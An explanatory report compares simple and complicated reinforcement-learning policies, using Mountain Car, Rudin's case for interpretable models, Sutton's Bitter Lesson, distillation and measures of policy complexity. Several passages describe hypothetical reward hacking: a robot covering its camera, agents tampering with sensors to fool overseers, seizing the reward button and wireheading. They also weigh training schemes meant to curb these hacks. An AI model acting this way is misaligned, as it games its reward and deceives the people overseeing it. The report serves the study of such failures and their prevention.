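# Are simpler learned policies more reliable, interpretable and desirable than complicated ones?

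## What a learned policy is, and what makes one simple or complicated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, but isn't shown what the right action was. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. This produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. A policy can be short enough to fit on one line of paper, or it can consist of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can understand by reading them. Researchers disagree about whether short policies are better, and about whether "better" should mean easier for people to understand, steadier when conditions change, or more likely to do what the designers intended.

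### States, actions, rewards

The definitions in OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on the subject, are the usual ones. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An observation is the agent's view of that state, which may leave things out. The agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward arrives. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

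$$R = r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Many training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step it is delayed, so that earlier rewards count for more. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With or without discounting, training aims to find a policy with the highest average return. The return is averaged because both the environment and the policy may involve chance.

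In Mountain Car, a small standard task, an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the specification that most researchers now use, defines the state as two numbers, the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and its velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07). The three actions are push left, don't push and push right. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, the flag stands at 0.5, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. A return of −120 therefore means that the car took 120 steps, and −200 normally means that it never arrived.

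The obvious policy, always pushing right, fails because the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025. A car that starts at −0.5 and always pushes right climbs to about −0.27, rolls back and repeats this until time runs out. To reach the flag, it first has to back up the opposite hill and use the descent to gather speed.

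### Four ways to write a policy down

The plainest form is a linear policy. For each action it computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the observed numbers plus a constant, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Mountain Car has three actions and two observed numbers, so a linear policy for it consists of nine numbers. Here is one that a person could write by hand:

| Action | Weight on position | Weight on velocity | Constant |
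|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Don't push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push right | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |

Suppose the car is at position −0.5 and rolling left with a velocity of −0.02. The score for pushing left is −100 × −0.02 = 2, the score for not pushing is 0, and the score for pushing right is −2 + 0.1 = −1.9, so the car pushes left. At the same position but with a velocity of +0.02, the three scores are −2, 0 and 2.1, so the car pushes right. The nine numbers therefore make the car push in the direction it is already moving, and the small constant gets a stationary car going. Training is unlikely to produce such round numbers, but a trained linear policy for this task has the same nine parameters.

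It is also easy to see why the rule works. A push in the direction of motion always adds energy, so each swing tends to go higher than the last. Under Gymnasium's equations, a car starting at rest at −0.5 moves right to about −0.27, then left to about −1.17, near the edge of the track, and then right again through the valley and up to the flag. The trip takes roughly 120 steps.

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) describe the standard kind, in which each test compares one observed number with a threshold and the answer leads to another test or to an action. They also train rule lists, a narrower kind of tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. The Mountain Car rule can be written as a tree with one test. Pushing right scores higher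 than pushing left when 100*v* + 0.1 is greater than −100*v*, which means the velocity *v* is above −0.0005. Not pushing never scores highest. The tree is therefore "Is the velocity above −0.0005? If so, push right; if not, push left", and it chooses the same actions as the table.

One can also write it as a single line of code, which makes it a programmatic policy. Programs can contain arithmetic, loops and memory as well as tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents policies as short Python programs built from nested tests, with examples for a simulated swimming robot and the video game Pong. Part of the appeal, as the title suggests, is that people can edit the programs directly.

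A neural policy passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Stable Baselines3's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0*, a publicly available trained network, takes the same two numbers as the linear rule and also outputs three scores. It has two layers of 256 units between input and output. This requires 67,331 weights and constants, compared with nine for the linear rule: 768 going into the first layer, 65,792 between the two layers and 771 going to the output. The network's average return is −103.4, so it reaches the flag in about 103 steps on average. The extra 67,000 numbers seem to save perhaps fifteen steps, though the comparison is rough because the network's figure is an average over random starts and the linear rule's 120 steps come from a single start.

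Nobody could read the rule "push the way you are moving" off a list of 67,331 weights. But this network has only two inputs, so one could still see what it does by plotting its choice at every position and velocity. A policy that takes a camera image or a page of text has too many inputs to plot this way.

People use networks mostly because shorter forms of policy can't represent what many tasks require. A linear policy can use only straight lines to separate the states where it chooses one action from those where it chooses another, and many tasks need boundaries with more complicated shapes. Wabartha and Pineau, who work on readable policies, acknowledge that linear ones are not expressive enough for hard tasks. They propose, as a compromise, a policy made of a small, controllable number of linear pieces.

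The Mountain Car example also shows that "simple" can refer to the text of a policy or to what the agent does. The table, the tree and the line of code differ in length but describe identical behaviour. A large network trained to copy that behaviour would be a long description of something simple. Researchers have proposed formal measures that address which of the two senses to use. Until this report discusses those measures, it calls a policy complicated if its rule is long.

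### How training finds one

The form of a policy determines what training adjusts, whether that is the nine numbers, the thresholds in the tree, or the weights of the network. Silva and colleagues describe the two common training methods.

In policy-gradient training, the policy gives each action a probability. The agent runs an episode, and the method then changes every adjustable number a little, in the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely, and by an amount proportional to the reward that came with them. In symbols, the change in the parameters $\theta$ is

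$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the action taken at step *t*, $A_t$ is the discounted reward credited to it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Q-learning takes a less direct route. It estimates, for each state and action, the return that would follow, and the policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate. The Stable Baselines3 network is of this type, so its three scores are estimated returns.

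Both methods improve the policy through small adjustments, which favours networks because a slight change to a weight slightly changes the scores. Each test in a decision tree gives only yes or no, so the tree's output changes in jumps and the method has no slope to follow. Silva and colleagues therefore train a softened tree, in which each test gives a value between yes and no, and convert the tests to yes or no afterwards. Because of this difficulty in training, a short policy may exist but be hard to find.

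Mountain Car is hard to learn by trial and error because every failed episode returns −200, however close the car came to the flag. Early in training, the returns therefore give no information about what to improve until random pushing happens to bring the car to the flag. The network trained for 120,000 steps, and even late in training 7% of its actions were random. A person who knows some physics can write the nine-number table without any of this training.

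### A long rule is not a long plan

A plan is a sequence or branching tree of future actions meant to reach a goal. People who worry about complicated AI systems sometimes mean that the policy is complicated and sometimes that the plan is, but either can be simple while the other is complicated.

Murphy describes contextual bandit problems, in which the agent's action has no effect on what it encounters next. For example, an online advertising system picks an advertisement for a web page and receives a reward if the visitor clicks. The next page comes from the next visitor, regardless of which advertisement the system just showed. A trial in which a doctor picks one treatment for each new patient has the same structure. The policy may be a network with millions of weights, but it involves no planning because its choices don't affect later situations.

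A program for noughts and crosses can try every legal move, then every reply, and so on until each imagined game is over, and pick the move whose worst outcome is best. This rule takes perhaps twenty lines of code, but the plan it builds before the opening move is a tree with up to 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders of filling the board.

The nine-number policy for Mountain Car contains no plan, although the car seems to follow one when it goes right a little, backs up the far hill and then drives for the flag. The policy has no representation of the flag or of any future step, and the reversals result from the shape of the valley. A fixed list of about 120 pushes would be a plan in the full sense, and it would produce the same trip from the same start. But the list couldn't adjust if the car started somewhere else, whereas the policy uses the car's current velocity at every step.

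An experiment that replaces a large network with a small tree tests whether the rule can be shorter, but not whether the task can be done without foresight. Likewise, an argument that some real problems require long, branching plans does not show that they require long rules.

### Reliable, interpretable, desirable

Advocates of simplicity tend to claim that simpler policies are more reliable, more interpretable and more desirable, and each claim needs its own test. A policy is reliable if it keeps earning a high return when conditions differ from those of training. It is interpretable if a person can work out what it will do and why. It is desirable if it does what its designers wanted, which requires more than a high score on the reward they wrote down.

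The nine-number policy shows quite well that these properties can occur separately. If the velocity sensor is connected backwards, the car pushes against its own motion, brakes, and settles at the bottom of the valley. The policy is as readable as before, but useless. With the sensor connected correctly, the policy is short, readable and dependable, but it would still do the wrong thing if the designers wanted the car to arrive gently, with a passenger in it. The reward counts only steps, and by Gymnasium's equations the car passes the flag at about two thirds of its top speed.

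Crashing through the flag is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a flaw in the reward while missing the real objective. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on training language models, illustrates the problem with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a family wishes on a magic talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for their son's death. This definition doesn't depend on a policy's length, and whether hacks tend to be simpler or more complicated than honest solutions is one of the main points in dispute.

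The answer matters most where a policy acts on the world. An agent's actions change the situation it faces next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs, so a mistake can lead to states that training never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Silva and colleagues point to healthcare and aviation, where staff must be able to follow a procedure step by step and hold a machine accountable for its decisions. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also an agent with a policy: the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the entire network. GPT-2 small, the model in the *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* experiments, has more than a hundred million weights and is tiny by current standards. If short policies could do such work, people could check them before use, as an engineer checks a circuit diagram. Otherwise,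 anyone who wants the capability has to accept a policy that no one has read and try to keep it safe through testing, monitoring and limits on what the system may do.

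## The main positions and their best arguments

Hardly anyone objects to a simple policy that works as well as a complicated one. People disagree about how often such a policy exists, and about what to do when nobody can find one. Four positions recur in the literature and in informal debate. A person can hold one position about credit scoring and another about language models.

### Prefer the simplest policy that does the job

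Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for simple models. She works mostly on prediction, such as predicting who will default on a loan. In this field, a black box is a model whose workings people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. People often train a black box for accuracy and then fit a second, simpler model to explain its outputs. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that they should stop doing this for decisions with serious consequences.

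A simpler model used to explain a black box must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it usually can't tell whether their own case is one of them. Even when the outputs agree, the two models may have based them on different facts.

The same thing can happen with a policy. Suppose an engineer runs the 67,331-weight network on Mountain Car and gives a safety inspector the one-test tree ("push the way you are moving") as an explanation of it. The network seems to reach the flag somewhat faster than the tree, so it presumably acts differently in some states, and the inspector would be misinformed about those states.

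Rudin argues that people should use a model they can read in the first place. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 facts. Rudin compares it with a short rule list learned from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check in a minute whether the court has the right age and record. A typing error among more than 130 inputs is much harder to catch. In slides for a talk, Rudin lists what the user of a black box has to trust, including that someone entered the information correctly and that the reported accuracy holds for the people in question.

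*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns (age, income, number of late payments) already mean something. Rudin attributes this to the Rashomon effect. As the operations-research society INFORMS (2026) reported from one of her talks, many models of very different form often predict almost equally well. This happens most when outcomes depend partly on chance, because then no model can do very well and many come close to the best possible score. A larger and more varied group of such models is more likely to include a short one. INFORMS gives the example of a public competition on credit data from the company FICO. The organisers assumed that no interpretable model could be comparably accurate, so they told entrants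 to build black boxes and then explain them. Rudin's team showed that an interpretable model could be comparably accurate.

This argument seems to carry over partly to policies. Many policies get the car to the flag within 200 steps, including the one-test tree with a slightly different threshold, but far fewer get it there in 103. As the designer asks for a higher return, fewer policies are good enough, and it becomes less likely that one of them is short. Rudin's evidence also comes from single predictions, where an error about one loan applicant doesn't affect who applies next. An agent's error changes the state it has to act in, so two policies that agree on 99% of states could still have very different returns.

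Rudin's argument concerns understanding and accuracy. The further claim, that simple behaviour is also more likely to be what the designers wanted, came up in 2024 in comments on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The post describes a method that discourages a language model from choosing words that earn suspiciously high reward. A commenter called Martin described the method as instilling a preference for simple, reliable plans. Martin wrote that such plans are more likely to be desirable once the system is in use, "but it's a heuristic, not a proof", and that they are also more likely to be interpretable and robust. Another commenter suggested a possible reason, that elaborate deceptions are unstable. An agent that fools its overseers by tampering with a dozen sensors has to get all twelve right, and a small change in the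 surroundings may expose it. If much bad behaviour is like this, preferring simple plans would screen some of it out.

Both advocates allow exceptions. In an interview with AIhub, Rudin accepts black boxes where a person can correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines the organs in a medical scan and a human fixes the lines. Rudin also says that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. This is a large concession, since language models are the policies that most worry many people in the LessWrong discussion. Martin gave a more personal answer to hard cases. When a problem turns out to have only a complicated, unreliable solution, Martin typically looks for a new plan "or a new problem". That is sensible advice for people who can choose their problems, but a hospital that has to treat whoever arrives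 has less freedom to follow it.

### Hard problems need complicated policies

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurred across fields over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a general method that uses ever cheaper computing outperforms the carefully designed program.

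Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

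In the essay's second lesson, which bears more directly on policies, Sutton argues that the contents of minds are enormously complex. He says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because these are all part of a complicated outside world. In his view, designers should build in only the methods that let a system discover this complexity for itself.

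Sutton argues against building in human knowledge by hand, which doesn't rule out a decision tree that a computer learned from experience. But the essay still counts against requiring every policy to be short enough to read, because that also imposes a human limit on what the system can learn. Sutton's preferred methods are themselves simple. The update rule for policy-gradient training fits on one line, and a program that searches all of noughts and crosses takes about twenty lines. Sutton's position is therefore compatible with preferring simple training procedures, but not with expecting them to produce simple policies.

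There is also a mathematical reason to think that most policies are long. Suppose an agent observes *n* yes-or-no facts and chooses between two actions. There are $2^n$ possible situations, and a policy assigns one of the two actions to each, so the number of different policies is

$$2^{2^n}$$

With 20 facts there are 1,048,576 situations and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ policies. In any fixed binary code for writing policies down, fewer than $2^{1000}$ policies have a description shorter than 1,000 bits, because there are fewer than $2^{1000}$ strings that short. That is less than one in $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ of all policies. If the right action varied from situation to situation without any pattern, a short policy would have practically no chance of being the right one.

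But real tasks have patterns. Mountain Car has infinitely many possible states, yet a good policy for it fits on one line. So the counting argument shows that short policies are rare among all possible policies, but not whether they are rare among useful ones. For some tasks, they do seem to be. A policy that answers questions about a hundred thousand subjects has to contain the facts or look them up. Looking them up would allow a shorter policy, but it would move the complexity into a library that somebody then has to trust.

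In the LessWrong discussion, a second commenter replied to Martin with a similar objection, writing that some real problems are best addressed by complicated, unreliable plans because no simple, reliable plan would solve them. The commenter added, "And sometimes there are simple reliable plans to seize control of the reward button." This second point is more worrying, because a preference for short solutions makes cheating more likely if cheating is the shortest way to a high reward.

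Penalising complexity can favour either honest behaviour or cheating, depending on which takes fewer instructions to describe. Suppose a cleaning robot receives reward when its camera sees no mess. Cleaning the room properly earns 90 and takes 300 instructions, while putting a cloth over the camera earns 100 and takes 5. Without a penalty, training favours the cloth by 10 points. If the designers subtract 0.1 for each instruction, cleaning scores 60 and the cloth scores 99.5, so the cloth's lead grows to 39.5 points. But suppose instead that the camera is so hard to tamper with that the cheat takes 300 instructions, and the room is so easy to clean that cleaning takes 5. With the same rewards and penalty, cleaning scores 89.5 and the cheat scores 70. The designers therefore need to know which solution is longer to predict whether the penalty will help, and if they know that, they have probably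 already noticed the cheat.

The second commenter concluded that it is hard to avoid sorting good plans from bad ones by looking at what they would actually do. People who take this view think the sensible response to a complicated policy is to get better at studying it, by examining the network's internal workings, testing it in many conditions and monitoring it in use. They can point out that people already rely on pilots and surgeons, whose brains nobody fully understands, because they have been trained and examined and are supervised. The comparison has limits, because people have long experience of how other people fail and much less of how networks do.

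Sutton's recent work would make learned policies harder to study. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and a former student discuss Oak Lab, the company they founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. A policy that keeps changing in use can stop matching what an inspector found in it a month earlier. This is also true of short policies, but an inspector can recheck a policy of nine numbers every day.

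### Learn with a complicated policy, then run a simple one

The policy that does the learning need not be the one that goes into use, though the two views so far assume it is. In distillation, engineers train a complicated policy, the teacher, and then train a simpler one, the student, to imitate it. They deploy the student and can discard the teacher. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* produces its short Python programs this way, with a trained network as the teacher.

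The case for distillation begins with the idea that a short policy may exist but be hard to find, because trees and programs are poorly suited to training by small adjustments. Someone who trains a small tree directly and gets a poor result might wrongly conclude that the task needs a big policy, when it only needs a big model during training.

A teacher also turns a hard kind of learning into an easier one. Once a network has got through the uninformative early episodes of Mountain Car and learned the task, engineers can record its choice in each of 10,000 states almost at once. A computer can then try every threshold for a one-test tree and keep the one that disagrees with the network least often. This step requires no trial and error in the environment, and it works even though a tree has no gradient to follow.

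Imitation has a well-known weakness. Suppose the student copies the teacher correctly 99% of the time and its errors fall at random. Over a trip of 120 steps, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

In Mountain Car, a single wrong push wastes a step or two. In a task with less margin for error, one wrong action can take the student into states that the teacher never visited, where the student has no examples to follow and is likely to go wrong again. The usual remedy is to run the student, record the states it reaches, label each with the action the teacher would take there, and retrain the student on the larger dataset, repeating this for several rounds. This works only if the teacher chooses good actions in those states, which it may not do if it never made such mistakes itself.

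Rudin's objection to explanations applies when people keep running the network and use the student tree to explain it, because the tree is an imperfect copy and can mislead them about what the network does. If they run the tree itself, its disagreements with the network no longer mislead anyone, because the tree makes the decisions. It doesn't need to be a faithful copy as long as it earns a good return. Rudin's argument is therefore a reason to let the tree control the machine, but also a reason not to use the same tree to explain a network that controls it.

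The safety argument for distillation is that the unreadable policy is used only in training, which can often take place in a simulator where mistakes do little harm. People can inspect the student before it is deployed. But the student learns from the teacher's actions, so if the teacher found a way to cheat, the student will probably learn to cheat too. Proponents hope that a reader could spot the cheat in a twenty-line program and delete it. This works only if the student is short enough to read, and a tree that needs 5,000 tests to match its teacher is too long. Sutton's side can also reply that no student of readable size may come close to its teacher on the tasks people most want help with, such as open-ended conversation.

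### Simplicity stands in for something else

Someone may accept that simple policies are often reliable but doubt that simplicity is the reason. Simple policies also tend to have other properties, and one of these could be the cause. If so, engineers could aim for that property directly and keep using large networks.

Simpler policies may be more reliable because they use fewer inputs. In the nine-number table for Mountain Car, the weights on position are all zero, so a broken position sensor doesn't change the policy's behavior. This protection comes from ignoring position rather than from having few weights, since a network with 67,000 weights that received only the velocity would be equally unaffected. The table still fails if someone reverses the velocity sensor. Short policies often ignore more inputs because they have less room for them. A decision tree with three tests can depend on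 at most three observed numbers, however many the agent receives, while a large network can use all of them, including any that happened to correlate with high reward in training but won't elsewhere.

A more cautious objective is another candidate. David Lindner, an AI safety researcher, describes one on the podcast AXRP (2025). The aim sounds like that of the people who prefer simple policies, since Lindner wants AI systems to pursue only strategies that humans can understand and oversee. The method, however, leaves the policy as large as it was and changes what training rewards. Ordinary training credits an action at step *t* with the rewards that follow it, while Lindner's credits it with the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks:

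$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{Lindner: } r_t + h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the overseer's rating. Suppose an agent could tamper with a test at step 3 and collect the reward at step 10. Ordinary training passes credit for that reward back to step 3 and strengthens the tampering. Lindner's scheme passes no credit back, so the tampering is reinforced only if a person looking at step 3 thinks it is a good idea. However, the agent loses the ability to discover good strategies that its overseers don't recognise as good, a real drawback that Sutton's essay would lead a reader to expect.

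An older proposal, quantilization, also limits how hard an agent pursues its objective. The agent starts from a trusted source of behaviour, such as what people usually do, and picks at random from the fraction *q* of it with the highest expected reward, rather than always taking the single best action. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted source. If people do something disastrous once in a million decisions and *q* is 1%, the agent does it at most once in ten thousand. This guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's length, so a huge network could satisfy it while a one-line rule that always takes the highest-scoring action might not.

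*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* relies on a third property, flatness. A policy sits at a flat optimum if small changes to it barely lower its reward, and at a sharp one if they lower it steeply. A comment on the post illustrates the difference with a mathematics exam, in which an honest student who is tired scores 60% instead of 80%, while a cheat who is tired gets caught and scores 0% instead of 100%. Cheating is the sharp optimum because it scores higher when everything goes right, but slightly worse versions of it score nothing. The post suggests that much reward hacking also sits at sharp optima, and that training which avoids them would therefore avoid many hacks.

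Flat policies are not always simple ones, according to the post, which gives the example of wireheading, where an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Suppose this takes five particular actions in a row. The plan is simple to state, but an agent that got one action wrong would earn very little. If each action went wrong 10% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed in only 59% of attempts. The plan is therefore both short and sharp, so penalising sharpness might catch it where penalising length would not.

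This only partly answers the second commenter's point about the reward button, because a capable agent could learn to recover from slips. Similarly, in the comment about the exam, a student who far outclasses the teacher can get away with cheating even when tired, so cheating is no longer a sharp strategy. The second commenter predicted that pressure towards robustness, if nobody checks the result, would produce either an extremely robust but unintelligent policy or "wireheading with error-correction". Simplicity, flatness and short inputs are all proxies for good behaviour, and they can fail in much the same way as a proxy for the designers' goals.

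### The questions that divide them

These positions make different predictions, so evidence can favour one over another. Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. What counts as simple? A policy can have a short text, use little of what it observes, or produce behaviour that is easy to describe. If measures of these things rank policies in nearly the same order, the choice of measure hardly matters and people can get on with testing simplicity as such. If the rankings differ, an experiment on short programs says little about policies that are simple in another sense. A finding that one measure, such as the number of inputs, predicts good behaviour while length adds nothing would favour the view that simplicity is a stand-in.

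2. What does simplicity cost? Rudin's side would gain most from short policies that match large networks on tasks with many inputs and long episodes, with training that never used a network. If the short policies match only when a network has taught them, that supports distillation instead. A gap in return that widens steadily as tasks get harder would favour Sutton, particularly if better methods of training small policies failed to close it.

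3. Do people understand simple policies better? Researchers can test this by showing people a policy and asking them to predict its next action or to find a fault that someone has planted in it. Poor results would hurt the advocates of simple policies, and would hurt distillation just as badly, because a readable student is its whole purpose. The size at which understanding gives out also matters. If people lose track of a tree after thirty tests, then "interpretable" is the wrong word for one with a thousand. Sutton's side would benefit if tools for studying networks let people find planted faults just as often.

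4. Do simple policies survive change? A fair test takes a short and a long policy with equal returns in training and puts both in new conditions. If the short one keeps more of its return, that counts in favour of simplicity, unless the advantage disappears once the network receives the same few inputs. In that case the inputs were responsible. Large networks might also do better after training on a wide enough range of conditions. A designer who can afford such training would then have less reason to give up the network.

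5. Do simple policies resist reward hacking? The example of the robot and the camera shows that a preference for short solutions can help or hurt. What would settle the matter is a survey of actual hacks that records how long each one is compared with the honest solution. Mostly long hacks would support Martin's heuristic, and mostly short ones would make it dangerous. If sharpness picked out the hacks and length didn't, designers should penalise sharpness. For distillation, the thing to find out is whether students inherit their teachers' hacks and whether readers notice them.

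6. Do hard tasks allow simple policies at all? The evidence here is lopsided. One short policy that does a job everybody thought needed a large network settles the matter for that job, whereas a hundred failed attempts to find one may reflect only the difficulty of the search. Whether hard tasks need long plans is a separate matter. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, for example, doubt that very long plans gain much in an unpredictable world, and they could be right even if every useful policy turned out to have billions of weights. Sutton's side would have to give ground if machines already in service did difficult work with rules that an engineer can write on a page.

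## Ways to measure how simple a policy is

The usual measure of a policy's simplicity is its number of parameters, which is nine for the linear Mountain Car rule and 67,331 for the trained network.

### Parameters and tree nodes

Parameters are easy to count, but each one counts the same no matter how much information it holds. Six of the nine numbers in the hand-written table are zero, and deleting them wouldn't change what the car does. A single number can also hold a lot of information if it has enough digits. A weight written to 300 decimal places can store the answers to almost 1,000 yes-or-no questions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) calls this information smuggling and therefore recommends penalising a network's full information content.

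The count also depends on what one takes as given. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a 7.6-billion-parameter language model at school mathematics, but trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number sets the strength of a fixed, partly random change to the model's weights. Accuracy on a standard set of word problems rose from 76% to 91%. It is hard to say whether this is a 13-parameter policy, because someone who already has the original model needs only the 26 bytes, while anyone else also needs the model's 7.6 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues also mention that earlier training of this family of models may have included similar problems. If so, the 13 numbers may mostly bring out an existing ability.

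*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) found that networks often need far fewer free parameters than they contain. The method restricts training to a few directions in the space of all weights, then adds more until good solutions first appear. The number of directions required varied little between networks of very different sizes, so a large part of the parameter count reflects the choice of network.

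People measure the simplicity of a decision tree by its number of tests, its number of leaves (the end points, each of which gives an action) or its depth, the longest chain of tests from top to bottom. Depth is the largest number of tests a person has to work through to follow one decision. The number of leaves better reflects how much they have to read to know the whole policy. A tree of depth 10 may have as few as 11 leaves, if it is a rule list, or as many as 1,024.

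Tree size depends on which tests the designer allows. Suppose the correct rule is to push right whenever the position plus ten times the velocity is above zero. A tree that tests one observed number at a time can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase, and each step needs another test, whereas a tree that can test the sum needs only one.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a policy down in a fixed code, and it applies to tables, trees, programs and networks alike. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the standard definition, which relies on a prefix code, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A reader of such a code always knows where a description ends. If $|f|$ is the length of the codeword for policy $f$, the lengths must satisfy

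$$\sum_f 2^{-|f|} \le 1$$

Under this limit, at most $2^k$ policies have a description of *k* bits or fewer, so simple policies are scarce, as in the earlier count of bit strings. A guarantee about performance on new examples is also based on this scarcity, and it is relevant to whether simple policies are more reliable in new conditions.

The Mountain Car rule fits in one line of Python, `2 if v > -0.0005 else 0`, where 2 means push right and 0 means push left. At 8 bits per character, its 23 characters take 184 bits. The linear policy, which behaves the same way, takes 288 bits when its nine numbers are stored at 32 bits each. The network takes about 2.2 million bits at the same precision.

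None of these figures is the true one, because a policy's length depends on the code used to describe it. An engineer could design a code in which the single bit 0 stands for the Mountain Car rule and every other policy's description begins with 1. The rule would then be one bit long, and every other description would be only one bit longer than before. The same method can make any particular policy look simple, but by the scarcity argument it can't work for all policies at once.

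A partial remedy is to measure a policy by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses this measure to compare agents. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, which can easily be thousands of bits. That hardly matters for a policy of a billion bits, but it makes this bound too loose to show whether a rule of 184 bits is simpler than one of 288.

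No general procedure can find the shortest program, either, so a policy may be simple even if nobody has found a short program for it. The 2.2 million bits are therefore only an upper limit on the network's complexity. Some of them probably don't affect its choices. The network stores an estimated return for every action, but the policy needs only the boundaries between the regions where each action has the highest estimate. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares how the complexity of the boundaries and the estimates grows with the size of the problem, and distinguishes cases in which the boundaries' complexity grows more slowly.

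Another measure is the description length of the actions, which can differ greatly from the description length of the rule that produces them. In an example from Hernández-Orallo, an environment produces a sequence of observations with no pattern, and the agent earns the most reward by repeating each one. If the observations are random bits, a record of 1,000 actions takes about 1,000 bits to write down, yet the policy is just "copy the input". In Mountain Car, the rule is short and so is the record, because the 120 or so pushes consist of one run to the right, one to the left and another to the right.

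Some training methods try to make the record of an agent's actions easier to compress. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) adds a bonus when a second model can predict the agent's action from the previous action and internal summaries of the current and next states, which favours regular, cyclical movement. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) rewards action sequences that compress well, and reports faster learning than standard methods and often a higher final return. Both methods train neural networks, so the rules that produce the simple behaviour are still long.

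### Policy information

Policy information measures how much the agent's action depends on the state. In the notation of Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, it is

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(s)$ is how often state *s* occurs, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* there, and $P(a)$ is how often it chooses *a* overall. The fraction compares what the agent does in this state with what it does in general.

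Take two equally likely states and two actions, left and right. An agent that always goes left has $\pi(a \mid s) = P(a)$ everywhere, so each logarithm is $\log_2 1 = 0$ and the policy information is 0 bits. An agent that goes left in one state and right in the other chooses each action half the time overall, but with certainty once the state is known. The result is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. If the agent follows that second rule only 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, it has

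$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

An agent that tosses a fair coin in both states also scores 0, since the state makes no difference to it.

Policy information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. Mountain Car has three actions, so the limit is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits for both the one-line rule and the network with 67,331 weights. Policy information also depends on how often each state occurs. If one of the two states in the example occurs 99% of the time, the rule that takes a different action in each state has only 0.08 bits, even though the rule itself is unchanged.

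*The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* describes policy information as the average number of bits needed to encode a policy. These bits measure how much information about the state has to reach the part of the agent that acts, per decision. Policy information therefore differs from description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the policy down once.

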